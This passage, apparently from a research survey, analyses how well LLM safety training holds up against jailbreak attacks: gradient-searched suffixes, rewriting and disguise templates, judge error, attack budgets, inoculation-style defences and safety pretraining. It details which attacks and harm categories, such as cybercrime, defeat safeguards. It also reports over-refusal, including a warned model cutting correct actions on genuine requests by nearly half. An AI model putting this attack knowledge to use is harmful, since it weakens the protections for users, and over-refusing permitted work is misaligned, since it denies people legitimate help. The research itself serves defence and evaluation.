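Larger models helped mainly against gradient search. Between the Qwen2.5 assistants with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed for 50% ASR with gradient search rose from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, a factor of 20. For ready-made disguises it rose from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, and these still succeeded on 94% of the requests to the larger model. Some of the increase for gradient search arises because each gradient step takes about five times as much computation on the larger model, by the paper's formula. Adjusting for this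 leaves an increase closer to a factor of four.

Qwen3-4B provides a more direct test, because it has a sister version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The results depended on the attack:

| Attack on Qwen3-4B | ASR at ten steps, ordinary | ASR, safety-trained | TFLOPs to 50% ASR, ordinary | TFLOPs, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Ready-made disguises | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
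| Gradient search | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The extra training helped against rewriting, made little difference against disguises and left the model easier to break with gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the attacks used in training were in natural language, while gradient search finds odd strings of tokens unlike anything in that data. Against rewriting, the ordinary model was more robust when the attacker used little computation, and the safety-trained model was more robust when the attacker used more.

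The averages also hid differences between kinds of harm. With ready-made disguises, breaking the safety-trained Qwen3 model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. The extra training made attacks more efficient for cybercrime and other illegal activities, so the model has much less protection against cybercrime than the average suggests. Ehghaghi and colleagues think uneven training data is the likely reason, citing earlier work in which some categories of harm had more than three times as many examples as others.

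In a transfer test, gradient search on a small Qwen2.5 model produced suffixes that succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests when used against Qwen3-8B. (The source is a Tulu 3 model in the methods section but the small Qwen in the results.) The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off. Further computation improved the suffixes against the small model but not against Qwen3-8B, so the target didn't need more safety training to withstand this extra effort.

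The models ranked in nearly the same order on JailbreakBench, and most of these patterns recurred. The two benchmarks aren't fully independent, because some of JailbreakBench's requests come from HarmBench.

### How judge errors accumulate

False positives inflate the ASR of repeated sampling and also distort the cost multiplier. If the judge recognises every real success but also counts a share *f* of the failures as successes, *p* + *f*(1 − *p*) replaces *p* in the formula for repeated attempts.

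In the worked example, a false-positive rate (*f*) of 2% lowers the apparent cost multiplier from 10.5 to 4.2. False positives add roughly the same amount to both models' flag rates, which is large compared with the trained model's 1%. They can therefore make protection seem to fade as attacker effort rises when it hasn't.

In Mu's comparison of six judges, the best one wrongly passed 5.8% of failed responses in one human-labelled dataset and 3.9% in another. It splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. If errors at the higher rate were independent, the multiplier of 10.5 would be measured as 2.4. Real errors probably distort the multiplier less, because judges seldom pass plain refusals and tend to give near-identical answers the same verdict. Another judge was wrong about more than a third of the responses it flagged in the second dataset, which contained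 no refusals.

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% according to the keyword check, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language model. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. Repeating the requests did break the model, but the measured success rate depended on the judge. Some of the answers that the keyword check counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

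The choice of judge can change estimates of attacker effort even more. Biroli scored the same responses with two safety classifiers. The first flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the second flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample without knowing the verdicts found that 14% of the responses flagged by the first classifier were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. The estimated number of attempts needed to get a harmful response from the smaller Qwen assistant to the hardest of the 400 requests was about 100 using the first classifier and about 20,000 using the second. This 200-fold difference is far larger than most of the multipliers that studies attribute to safety training.

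False positives can also lower the measured attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the judge flagged an answer, then reviewed the flagged answers by hand. If a reviewer overruled the judge, the request counted as unbroken, even though further attempts might have succeeded. They say this is why Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appear to plateau at high numbers of attempts. Without that explanation, readers could mistake the plateau for lasting robustness.

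Rewriting attacks are also hard to measure because the request can change meaning as it is rewritten. The judge in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study saw only the latest version of the prompt, not the original request. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asked how to download pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt asked how to share open-source software, and the judge scored the harmless answer as a successful attack. Some of the rewriting successes in the paper's tables are probably of this kind, though the paper doesn't report how many.

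A judge's accuracy on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) examine changes in the attack, the target model and the type of request, and conclude that language-model judges do not measure adversarial robustness reliably. All three can change when researchers compare a new defence with an old one under stronger attacks.

### When the attack is too small

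Small attack budgets cause the opposite error by making a defence look stronger than it is. A model that complies with a request 1% of the time will refuse it ten times in a row about 90% of the time, but at least one of 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Feng and colleagues warn that models that seem robust in standard tests can be much less robust under large-scale sampling.

Stopping early also cuts off attacks that search for a better prompt before the search has had time to work. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed ten gradient steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates per request, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 128,000 for the same type of attack. The finding that gradient search "never" reached 50% on Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning therefore applies only to the first ten steps. The same limit applies to the surprising result for Qwen3-4B, whose safety-trained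 version was easier to break early in the search. These data don't show whether it would still be easier to break after 250 steps.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found that models can look more robust than they are when the attack's search budget is small. The paper studied models that rank or score texts, where an attack succeeds if it makes a worse text outscore a better one. No judge has to interpret an answer, so judge error can't explain the effect. The searches ran for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, or up to about 131,000 candidates in total. Chat models may need different budgets, but these figures suggest that ten steps is a very light test.

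Giving attacks unequal budgets can reverse which one looks stronger. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a fictional-scenario template one response per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. The template succeeded on 32% of the requests and rewriting on 64%. When they allowed both at most five responses, the template reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of responses doesn't explain all of the difference. A developer who tested a defence only against the second version of the rewriting attack would have got a much more reassuring result than with the first.

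## Does inoculating people against persuasion survive stronger attacks?

Inoculation theory, developed by the social psychologist William McGuire in the early 1960s, describes how to make people's beliefs resist persuasion. Some AI researchers now draw on it to train language models. Like a test of safety training, an inoculation experiment has a treatment, a later attack, and an untreated group that faces the same attack. The difference between the groups is a protection gap, measured in points of belief instead of attack success rate (ASR). The question for training budgets is whether that gap survives when the attacker tries harder, but most of the experiments used a single attack of fixed strength.

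### Why unchallenged beliefs give way

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. They stay confident, but they never practise defending the belief, so a strong argument can shake it once they have to listen. In another paper from the same series, McGuire calls such beliefs "overprotected" and compares the believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy but has no resistance to infection.

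A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. McGuire's equivalent, *refutational pretreatment*, shows someone a weakened argument against a belief they hold, together with its refutation, before the real persuasive attack. The refutation should make that particular counterargument less plausible, and the surprise of meeting any counterargument, which later researchers call *threat*, should give the person a reason to look for support for the belief. A *supportive pretreatment*, which gives only arguments in favour of the belief, should do little on its own, because people see no need to study reasons for something they think is obvious.

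McGuire tested the theory on four "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone around the participants shared. These were that people should have a chest X-ray every year, that they should see a doctor every year, that they should brush their teeth after every meal, and that penicillin had greatly benefited mankind.

Foster soon questioned the starting assumption in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (1968). In a pilot study, psychology students had five minutes to write arguments against six statements. They wrote about as many against the truisms as against more disputed statements, so they could think of objections to beliefs that hardly anyone challenged. But thinking of an objection is different from answering it. Foster also reports that when McGuire and a colleague asked students to defend truisms in writing without an outline,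 about half produced one argument or none.

### New arguments got past the refutation

McGuire's experiment used 168 students, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic ability. They read messages of about 600 words and had five minutes for each. A supportive message developed two arguments for a truism, and a refutational message rebutted two arguments against it. An attack on the truism followed immediately, setting out two counterarguments in detail. Among the students who had read refutations, some faced the same two counterarguments and others faced two new ones.

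Each pair of counterarguments was the familiar one for some students and the new one for others. The new arguments were therefore no stronger, on average, than the refuted ones. Students then rated their beliefs on a scale from 1 to 15. These are the average ratings when the pretreatment came before the attack:

| Pretreatment | No attack | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
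|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | n/a | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | n/a | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without pretreatment, the attack lowered belief by 2.50 points. Refutation alone prevented 89% of that loss when the attack repeated the refuted arguments and 1% when it used new ones. Supportive arguments alone prevented 24%, which was too little to rule out chance. The two together prevented 63% of the loss from refuted arguments and 52% from new ones.

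In this experiment, an attacker could get past the refutation by using a different argument, even one that was no better. This result is uncomfortable for developers, because switching to another known type of jailbreak may take no more effort than repeating the first.

The first column of the table shows that supportive arguments alone raised belief the most before any attack, yet they gave the least resistance to attacks overall. McGuire concluded that a treatment's immediate effect on a belief is a poor guide to the resistance it confers. Similarly, a developer who measures only how often a model refuses plain requests could misjudge how well it resists adversarial prompts.

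However, the finding that refutation failed completely against new arguments depends on the baseline. Students who read only a refutation and faced no attack averaged 11.30, more than a point below the untreated group. Measured from 11.30, the new arguments lowered scores by 1.34 points, about half the loss in the untreated group. The 11.30 may be partly chance, since some of the groups had only 24 people and students who read the refutation and then faced an attack using the same arguments averaged higher, at 12.16.

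McGuire suggested instead that people need time after the refutation to find their own supporting arguments, because they have never had to do it before. In two earlier experiments, refutation did protect against new arguments when the attack came two days or a week later. One of these was by Papageorgis and McGuire. According to the abstract quoted in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and Prebunking*, they expected immunisation to protect against alternative arguments as well as the refuted ones, and found that it substantially reduced the effect of the later attack. If McGuire was right, supplying supportive arguments alongside the refutation would make the delay unnecessary, which fits the bottom row of the table.

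He also predicted that the benefit would grow at first and then fade as people lost the motivation to defend the belief. The experiment had no delayed condition, so it couldn't test this.

### How large the effect is

McGuire's early papers reported too few statistics to reliably estimate the size of the inoculation effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues therefore repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Papageorgis had published in 1961, in *Sixty Years Later* (2023). They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and collected data from students at three Dutch universities, 679 of whom remained in the analysis. The students read about two truisms, one on antibiotics and one on investing in education. Two to seven days later, they faced a strong attack on both truisms.

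The attack lowered belief by 1.40 points after refutational pretreatment, 2.40 after supportive pretreatment and 2.22 with no pretreatment. Refutation therefore prevented about 37% of the loss that occurred without pretreatment. The gap in final ratings was smaller, with 11.51 for the refutation group and 10.91 for the untreated group, because reading the refutation had already lowered belief slightly before the attack.

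Refutation cut the loss from 3.04 points to 1.74 on education. The reduction on antibiotics, from 1.40 to 1.06, could easily be due to chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the original antibiotics texts, by then more than 60 years old, may have lost credibility.

Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 people who rated either belief below 10 after the treatment. The treatments themselves changed those ratings, so the exclusions may have removed somewhat different people from each group, which could have biased the comparison. The final groups were similar in size, so any bias is probably small.

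The best-known meta-analysis, by Banas and Rains in 2010, gave a similar estimate from other studies. According to Fransen and colleagues, it found an average advantage for inoculation over no treatment of *f* = 0.21 or 0.22, which for two equal groups is a little over 0.4 standard deviations. The advantage over supportive treatment was *f* = 0.11, but only about half of the studies made this comparison. The meta-analysis left out McGuire's own experiments because they reported too little data.

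These effects are moderate. In the replication, inoculation's advantage over no treatment (*f* = 0.21) was also about half the conservative estimate for the original experiment (0.43). Inoculated people still lose a good part of their belief after reading one essay, and an untreated group keeps some of its belief.

Recent research on misinformation often uses *prebunking*, which warns people about manipulation techniques before they encounter them. In a 2022 study by Roozenbeek and colleagues with 29,116 participants, short videos improved people's ability to recognise these techniques by about 5% on average. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues covers how credible people find misinformation, whether they intend to share it, and how well they distinguish it from accurate information.

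Fransen and colleagues regard teaching people to spot manipulation as a different process from McGuire's treatment, which strengthens one belief by getting people to think about the arguments for it. Teaching people to spot manipulation could cover many topics at once, but people who recognise a misleading message may still be influenced by it. Improved recognition is therefore no substitute for measuring how much persuasion a belief withstands.

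### More attacks, later attacks and stronger attacks

"Stronger attack" can refer to several changes that call for different remedies. If people forget the treatment, repeating it in a booster session may help. If the attacker uses arguments the treatment didn't cover, the treatment needs to be broader. Neither remedy necessarily helps if the attacker repeats the attack or makes the same case more persuasively.

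Of the ways to strengthen a persuasive attack, repetition has been tested most directly. In *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, Ivanov, Pfau and Parker (2009) ran a four-phase experiment with 433 participants who faced competing persuasive messages about attitudes they already held. They found that refutational pretreatment lost some of its protective effect after an additional attack, but still worked better than supportive messages, messages that tried to restore the attitude after an attack, or no message.

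This is evidence against a complete collapse after a second attack, but it doesn't establish that the gap between the treated and untreated groups shrank. An extra attack can also weaken attitudes in the untreated group, and if both groups lose the same amount, the treated group is worse off but the gap stays the same. Any extra time before the second attack would also allow some forgetting, so a study with successive attacks needs a group that waits equally long but faces only one attack.

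In the 2009 experiment, the pretreatment worked equally well whether the additional attack repeated the first or differed from it. This contrasts with McGuire's result for refutation alone, but his "new" arguments were ones the refutation had not covered, while Ivanov and colleagues compared the second attack with the first. A second attack that differs from the first may still use an argument that the pretreatment covered.

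The effectiveness of inoculation also depends on whether the message matches the person's attitude. *The Interaction Effect of Attitude Base and Multiple Attacks* (2012) distinguished attitudes based mainly on reasoning from those based mainly on feeling. Inoculation messages that matched the basis of the attitude produced more resistance than mismatched ones. Messages that combined reasoning and feeling did as well as matching ones, which is useful when the basis of a person's attitude is unknown.

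McGuire's idea that some delay helps complicates the evidence on delay. Inoculation can still have an effect weeks or months later, but the 2010 meta-analysis suggested, based on limited research, that the effect weakens after about 13 days. The replication used an interval of only two to seven days, so its result doesn't show how long the protection lasts. A trial that found strong protection after a booster wouldn't show that people could resist a better argument, because researchers would have to change the attack to test that.

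An early study, *Resistance to Persuasion* (Szybillo and Heslin, 1973), tested inoculation on a controversial marketing issue and varied the attacker's credibility, the type of pretreatment and the interval before the attack. All the pretreatments gave some resistance, and refutational messages worked better than supportive ones. The benefit from supportive messages fits McGuire's prediction that people would use them more for beliefs they already knew to be controversial. However, the overall advantage of refutation does not rule out a smaller advantage against the more credible attacker.

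A clean test would expose treated and untreated people to attacks of at least two strengths, keeping the arguments and the delay the same, and compare the gap between the groups at each strength. As with ASR, the gap is not very informative once an attack has pushed both groups to the end of the scale.

McGuire warned against applying his findings to other kinds of attack. His participants had to read an authoritative-sounding message, and people might react differently if they chose to read it or heard the argument in person from friends or an authority figure.

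### Labelled falsehoods as a vaccine for models

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, apply the medical comparison to language models. Their method, *model immunization*, fine-tunes a model on false claims that are explicitly labeled and corrected. They recommend that these make up 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning tokens and that the rest be truthful material. Developers also have to keep the falsehoods separate from material the model should learn as fact.

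The idea is that misinformation has recurring features, such as invented citations and questions with a false premise, so a model that learns to recognise these features should reject false claims it has never seen. This is a claim about whether training covers unseen cases, which is close to the problem that McGuire's new arguments exposed.

Raza and colleagues trained four open models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs and 1,611 false claims with their corrections (5% of the examples). Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims held out from training, up from 45.8%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only half a point.

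The experiment compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained only on the truthful examples, so some of the improvement could come from additional fine-tuning of any kind. The 30-point gain in rejection was measured on a test made up entirely of falsehoods, so it does not show how often the models reject true claims. A model that had become more likely to reject any claim would also score better on this test, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge over-refusal as a risk.

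In a second experiment, they trained a model on health misinformation alone. It rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false scientific claims and 61.8% of false political claims. It averaged 65.2% on the two subjects it wasn't trained on, compared with 45.8% for the untrained models in the main experiment. That suggests some transfer, but the size of the gain is uncertain without the untrained model's score on each subject.

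More training data brought diminishing returns. These are the results for one model, Mistral 7B:

| Share of labelled falsehoods | Rejection of false claims | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The first 2% raised rejection by 17 points. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% raised it by only 1.5 points and lowered the knowledge test score by 1.9. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from varying the examples than from adding more, though Raza and colleagues didn't compare the two.

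Raza and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the attack either. They tested the trained model on fixed claims, without searching for more persuasive wordings or arguing back when it rejected a claim. They call for benchmarks that test whether a model resists prompts designed to draw misinformation out of it. They also propose "booster" updates for new falsehoods. These would extend the training to more falsehoods, whereas a booster session for people mainly repeats what they have already learned.

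Inoculation prompting is a different technique with a similar name. Developers use it when their training data contains behaviour they don't want. They add an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and becomes less likely to show it otherwise. The training doesn't include weakened attacks or refutations, so its results don't test McGuire's theory.

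### When a model distrusts a message and acts on it anyway

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods like McGuire's change what models do as well as what they say. They gave five models 196 false notices, each with a genuine counterpart. The false notices asked for credentials or payments, or gave wrong information about schedules, places and procedures. The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and the user then asked it to act on the notice with simulated tools.

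Models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Among notices rated 3 or lower, the rate of harmful action ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 99% for Qwen3 14B. McGuire measured belief, but correctly disbelieving a notice may not prevent harm when a model can send money or submit forms.

Kanaan and colleagues compared a short forewarning about fraud with two prebunks, which combined a forewarning with an example and an explanation of why such messages are unreliable. Neither kind of defence needs training, and the prebunks are close to refutational pretreatments. Compared with an unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful action by 8 to 21 percentage points on four of the models. Neither prebunk did better than the forewarning on any model, even when the examples had the same format as the attacks.

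In McGuire's theory, the refutation adds something that a warning alone lacks, but these models got no measurable extra benefit from it. In a separate test of credibility ratings, examples from an unrelated topic worked about as well as relevant ones, which also suggests that the models weren't using the specific refutation much. Results in people aren't always better. Kanaan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which inoculation helped people tell accurate from inaccurate content only when combined with a prompt to consider accuracy.

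The forewarning also made some models less useful. Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, in large part because it acted less often overall, and its correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%.

The study's results by type of notice approximate a test of protection against attacks of increasing strength, though the study wasn't designed as one. The false logistics notices succeeded more often than the other type on four of the five undefended models, and both types nearly always worked on the fifth, Qwen. The table gives the rates of harmful action for the first four.

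| Model | Logistics, no warning | Logistics, warning | Credentials and payments, no warning | Credentials and payments, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 75% | 48% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 95% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 82% | 34% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

On the first three models, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by fewer percentage points when the attack was the more successful kind. On Llama, the reduction was 18 points for logistics notices and 29 for notices about credentials and payments. But Llama's odds of harmful action (the ratio of harmful to harmless outcomes) fell by a factor of about four for both kinds of notice, so by that measure the protection was about the same. The two kinds of notice also differ in topic and in the kind of harm, so this isn't a controlled comparison of attack strength.

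Kanaan and colleagues did alter the attacks in other experiments. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered credibility ratings by almost one point but reduced harmful action by only 4.8 percentage points. When the user forwarded a notice and left the decision to the model, harmful action fell to 54% of its level when the user asked directly. Those experiments used models without the defences, so they measure how the attacks work but not how well protection lasts.

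Training gave better protection than prompting. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with correct actions, then tested them on 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages. They gave a control model the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The table shows rates of harmful action, with the trained results averaged over three runs.

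| Model and test | Original | Control training | Defensive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

The control training made both models more willing to act on false notices. This control is useful because it separates the effect of learning to refuse from that of learning to use the tools. The immunization study had no such check. For Llama with the rating question, the protection gap is 50 points against the original model and 70 against the control.

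Asking the model to rate the notice first also made the training look more effective than it would probably be in ordinary use. Without that question, Llama's gap against the original model fell from 50 points to 21, and its results varied too much between training runs to show a reliable advantage over the control. Gemma's training held up better, but in the rating-first test it acted correctly on 83.9% of genuine notices, compared with 99.3% for the control. These weaknesses appeared without a stronger attacker, and Kanaan and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and longer interactions for future work.

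### Where the comparison with people breaks down

McGuire's explanation is that after the treatment, people feel a belief is under threat, want to defend it, and spend the following days finding reasons. A language model has no comparable motive, and its weights stay the same between training and use, so a week's delay before an attack gives it no chance to prepare. The closer comparison is therefore the version of McGuire's experiment with no delay, in which refutation alone did little or nothing against new arguments, depending on the baseline.

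Forgetting also works differently in models than in people. A model's training doesn't fade with time alone, though later training can weaken it, as the loss of robustness in Tulu 3's later post-training stages showed. Even if the model doesn't change, its protection may fall over time because attackers can develop methods that its training didn't cover.

Repeated attacks on people and on models are also hard to compare. A person may still be affected by the first message when the second arrives, while a model starts each new conversation from the same weights, unless the product gives it a memory. The experiment by Ivanov and colleagues is therefore more like several messages within one conversation than hundreds of separate attempts. Two persuasive messages are also very few by the standards of automated jailbreaking.

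Like people, models can learn to resist particular examples without learning to resist others, so the important test for both is on arguments the treatment didn't cover. Models partly succeeded at resisting unfamiliar falsehoods and real scams, which shows that resistance can transfer to new examples without the felt threat involved in the human mechanism.

McGuire's results suggest testing whether training models on reasons for refusing helps them resist new attacks. His students resisted new arguments much better when they had read reasons for the belief as well as refutations of objections. Kanaan and colleagues trained their models to give the same refusal sentence for every false notice, while Raza and colleagues paired each false claim with its own correction. These two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether reasons help. A direct test would train one model on bare refusals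 and another on refusals with reasons, then attack both with arguments absent from the training data, first with a few attempts and then with many.

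## Should harmful text be removed from pretraining or explained?

Web text includes racist abuse, instructions for fraud, and technical material that could help someone build a weapon. A developer can remove such documents from the pretraining corpus, or keep their content and add material showing why it is harmful. If models were like McGuire's students, whose unchallenged beliefs gave way to the first strong argument, removing the documents would leave them unprepared. Experimental results so far seem mixed. Removing all kinds of harmful text made one set of small models slightly more willing to help with harmful requests, while removing text on one dangerous subject protected another set, even through long attacks on its weights.

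### How each approach works

Filtering has to use little computation per document, because a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) designed a two-stage filter to remove text that could help with biological weapons. A language model first extracted a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the whole corpus for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. For the rest, a small classifier could then judge whether the text was about the dangerous subject or only shared its vocabulary. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

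Explaining harmful text takes more steps. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, began by giving each web document a harm score, with 0 for safe text and 5 for the worst. Two models scored each document and the higher score counted, since missing a harmful document seemed worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. The treatment depended on the score:

- A language model rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 in an educational style. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.
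- Documents scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone asks for harmful help and an assistant refuses, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests something else.
- The same model then turned those refusals into articles about the ethics of the request, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
- In unsafe text, they inserted a warning marker at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. Safe text never contained the marker.

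SafeBeam, the search procedure that uses the marker, keeps several candidate continuations at each step of an answer and calculates how likely the marker is to come next in each. It drops the half where the marker is more likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

All this rewriting adds a lot of computation when the model being trained is small. Maini and colleagues generated more than 100 billion tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model. By the usual approximations (two operations per parameter for each token generated, six for each token of training), that is about a quarter of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Scoring may have taken even more, because one of the two scorers has seven billion parameters, and if it read all 600 billion tokens, it used about 1.4 times as much computation as the training run. But the computation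 for rewriting and scoring depends on the size of the corpus, not the size of the model being trained. For a model a hundred times as large, trained on the same corpus, it would be less than 2% of the total. Maini and colleagues also published their datasets, so other developers can reuse them.

### Training on safe text alone did worst

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus, then gave them nearly the same post-training, which included refusals and disguised harmful requests. The experiment therefore measured what safety work in pretraining adds to ordinary safety training. They tested the models at three points.

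Straight after pretraining, each base model was given the beginning of a harmful text to continue. The attack success rate (ASR) was 44% for the model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for the one with the full safety treatment, a gap of 33 points. After post-training, every model's ASR was "near-zero" on plain harmful requests from four benchmarks, so the gap almost disappeared. Fine-tuning the models on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, then raised the ordinary model's ASR to 38.8% and the safety-pretrained model's to only 8.4%, which brought the gap back to about 30 points.

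The middle figure isn't quite as low as it sounds. Maini and colleagues also write that the maths training nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's ASR, which implies it started at about 10%. Even so, a developer who tested only the finished assistants, with plain requests, could easily have concluded that the pretraining work had achieved very little. The benefit became visible when something disturbed the post-training. Customers routinely fine-tune models on harmless data, and an attacker who can do the same doesn't need any harmful examples.

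They also added the treatments one at a time and measured the ASR after the maths fine-tuning. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Pretraining text | ASR after maths fine-tuning | Gap compared with ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | n/a |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% | −5.0 points |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% | 5.2 points |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | 13.7 points |
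| Moral education added | 20.0% | 18.8 points |
| Warning markers added | 8.4% | 30.4 points |

Removing all the harmful text produced a worse model than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and a five-point difference between two training runs could partly be luck. It is safer to conclude only that filtering alone didn't help.

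They also credit moral education with the largest gain, but by their own figures it lowered the ASR by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals. Each step built on the earlier ones and added more synthetic text, so the table can't show what any treatment would do by itself.

The biggest drop, 11.6 points, came with the warning markers. Some of it may be due to SafeBeam, which changes how the model generates text, rather than to anything the model learned about refusing. When Maini and colleagues introduced the markers only in post-training, the ASR after the maths fine-tuning was about 30%, and they conclude that the markers are needed from pretraining. However, the model in that comparison had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the articles. Those had already brought the ASR down to 20% without markers, so their absence could account for a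 good part of the difference.

Safety pretraining didn't noticeably lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. In their introduction, Maini and colleagues mention a modest loss of helpfulness, but on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, they found no loss and possibly a small improvement.

### When to start explaining

The full treatment applied from the first token. Sam and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with the first one, tested whether it should start later. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, using only safe text until they added the safety material after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of the tokens. The 100% case, in which the model never saw the safety material, is the same as pure filtering.

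The experiments tested two ways of generating text: SafeBeam and ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely options. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
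| Gradient search | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues published these ASRs as graphs without exact values, so the results show how the models rank but not how many percentage points of protection separate them. Under ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models. This agrees with the earlier result, but the two are only partly independent because they share the same data and architecture. Sam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as further evidence that models that never see harmful text can become more likely to comply with harmful requests.

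Under ordinary decoding, the models that got less safety text were safer, at least before the maths fine-tuning. Safety text could appear throughout all 600 billion tokens for the model that introduced it at the start of training, compared with 480 billion for the model that introduced it 20% of the way through and 240 billion for the one that did so at 60%. Because timing and amount changed together, the experiment can't separate the benefit of a safe introduction from any harm done by too much safety text. A fairer test would give every model the same amount of safety text at different times.

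Only the gradient search involved much attacker effort. Sam and colleagues ran 500 steps against each model to find a suffix that would make it begin its answer with "Sure". They report in their introduction that starting at 20% or 60% made models more robust to this attack, but in their detailed results this holds only with SafeBeam. Under ordinary decoding, robustness didn't differ noticeably between starting points, or even between the models trained on safety material and the one that wasn't. So the advantage on plain requests didn't carry over to the harder attack. This could mean that the protection failed, or only that 500 steps were enough to break nearly every request on every model. Plotting ASR against search steps would distinguish the two.

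SafeBeam's better result came against a gradient search that wasn't adapted to it. The search was designed to raise the probability of a compliant opening and didn't account for the warning marker. Anyone who has the weights needed for gradient search can also generate text without SafeBeam, so the result is most relevant to a company that runs the model on its own servers and faces suffixes developed on another copy.

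The model trained with safety material from the beginning answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 5.8% for the 60% start and 6.0% for safe text alone. This suggests that rewriting preserved facts that filtering removed. Average scores across seven benchmarks differed little, ranging from 35.6% to 37.2%. Early starts also made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, but slightly less willing with SafeBeam.

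An early start seemed to change how the models represent harmful text. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate safe from unsafe passages using only the activations of a model's last layer. The classifiers did best on models that had seen the warning markers from the start, but all of them scored around 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the improvement was small. This result is consistent with SafeBeam's better performance on those models, because SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful text.

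Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours. Sam and colleagues repeated the answer sampling five times, but that doesn't show how much results would vary if they repeated the pretraining with the same settings. Small differences between starting points therefore deserve little weight.

### Taking out a single subject

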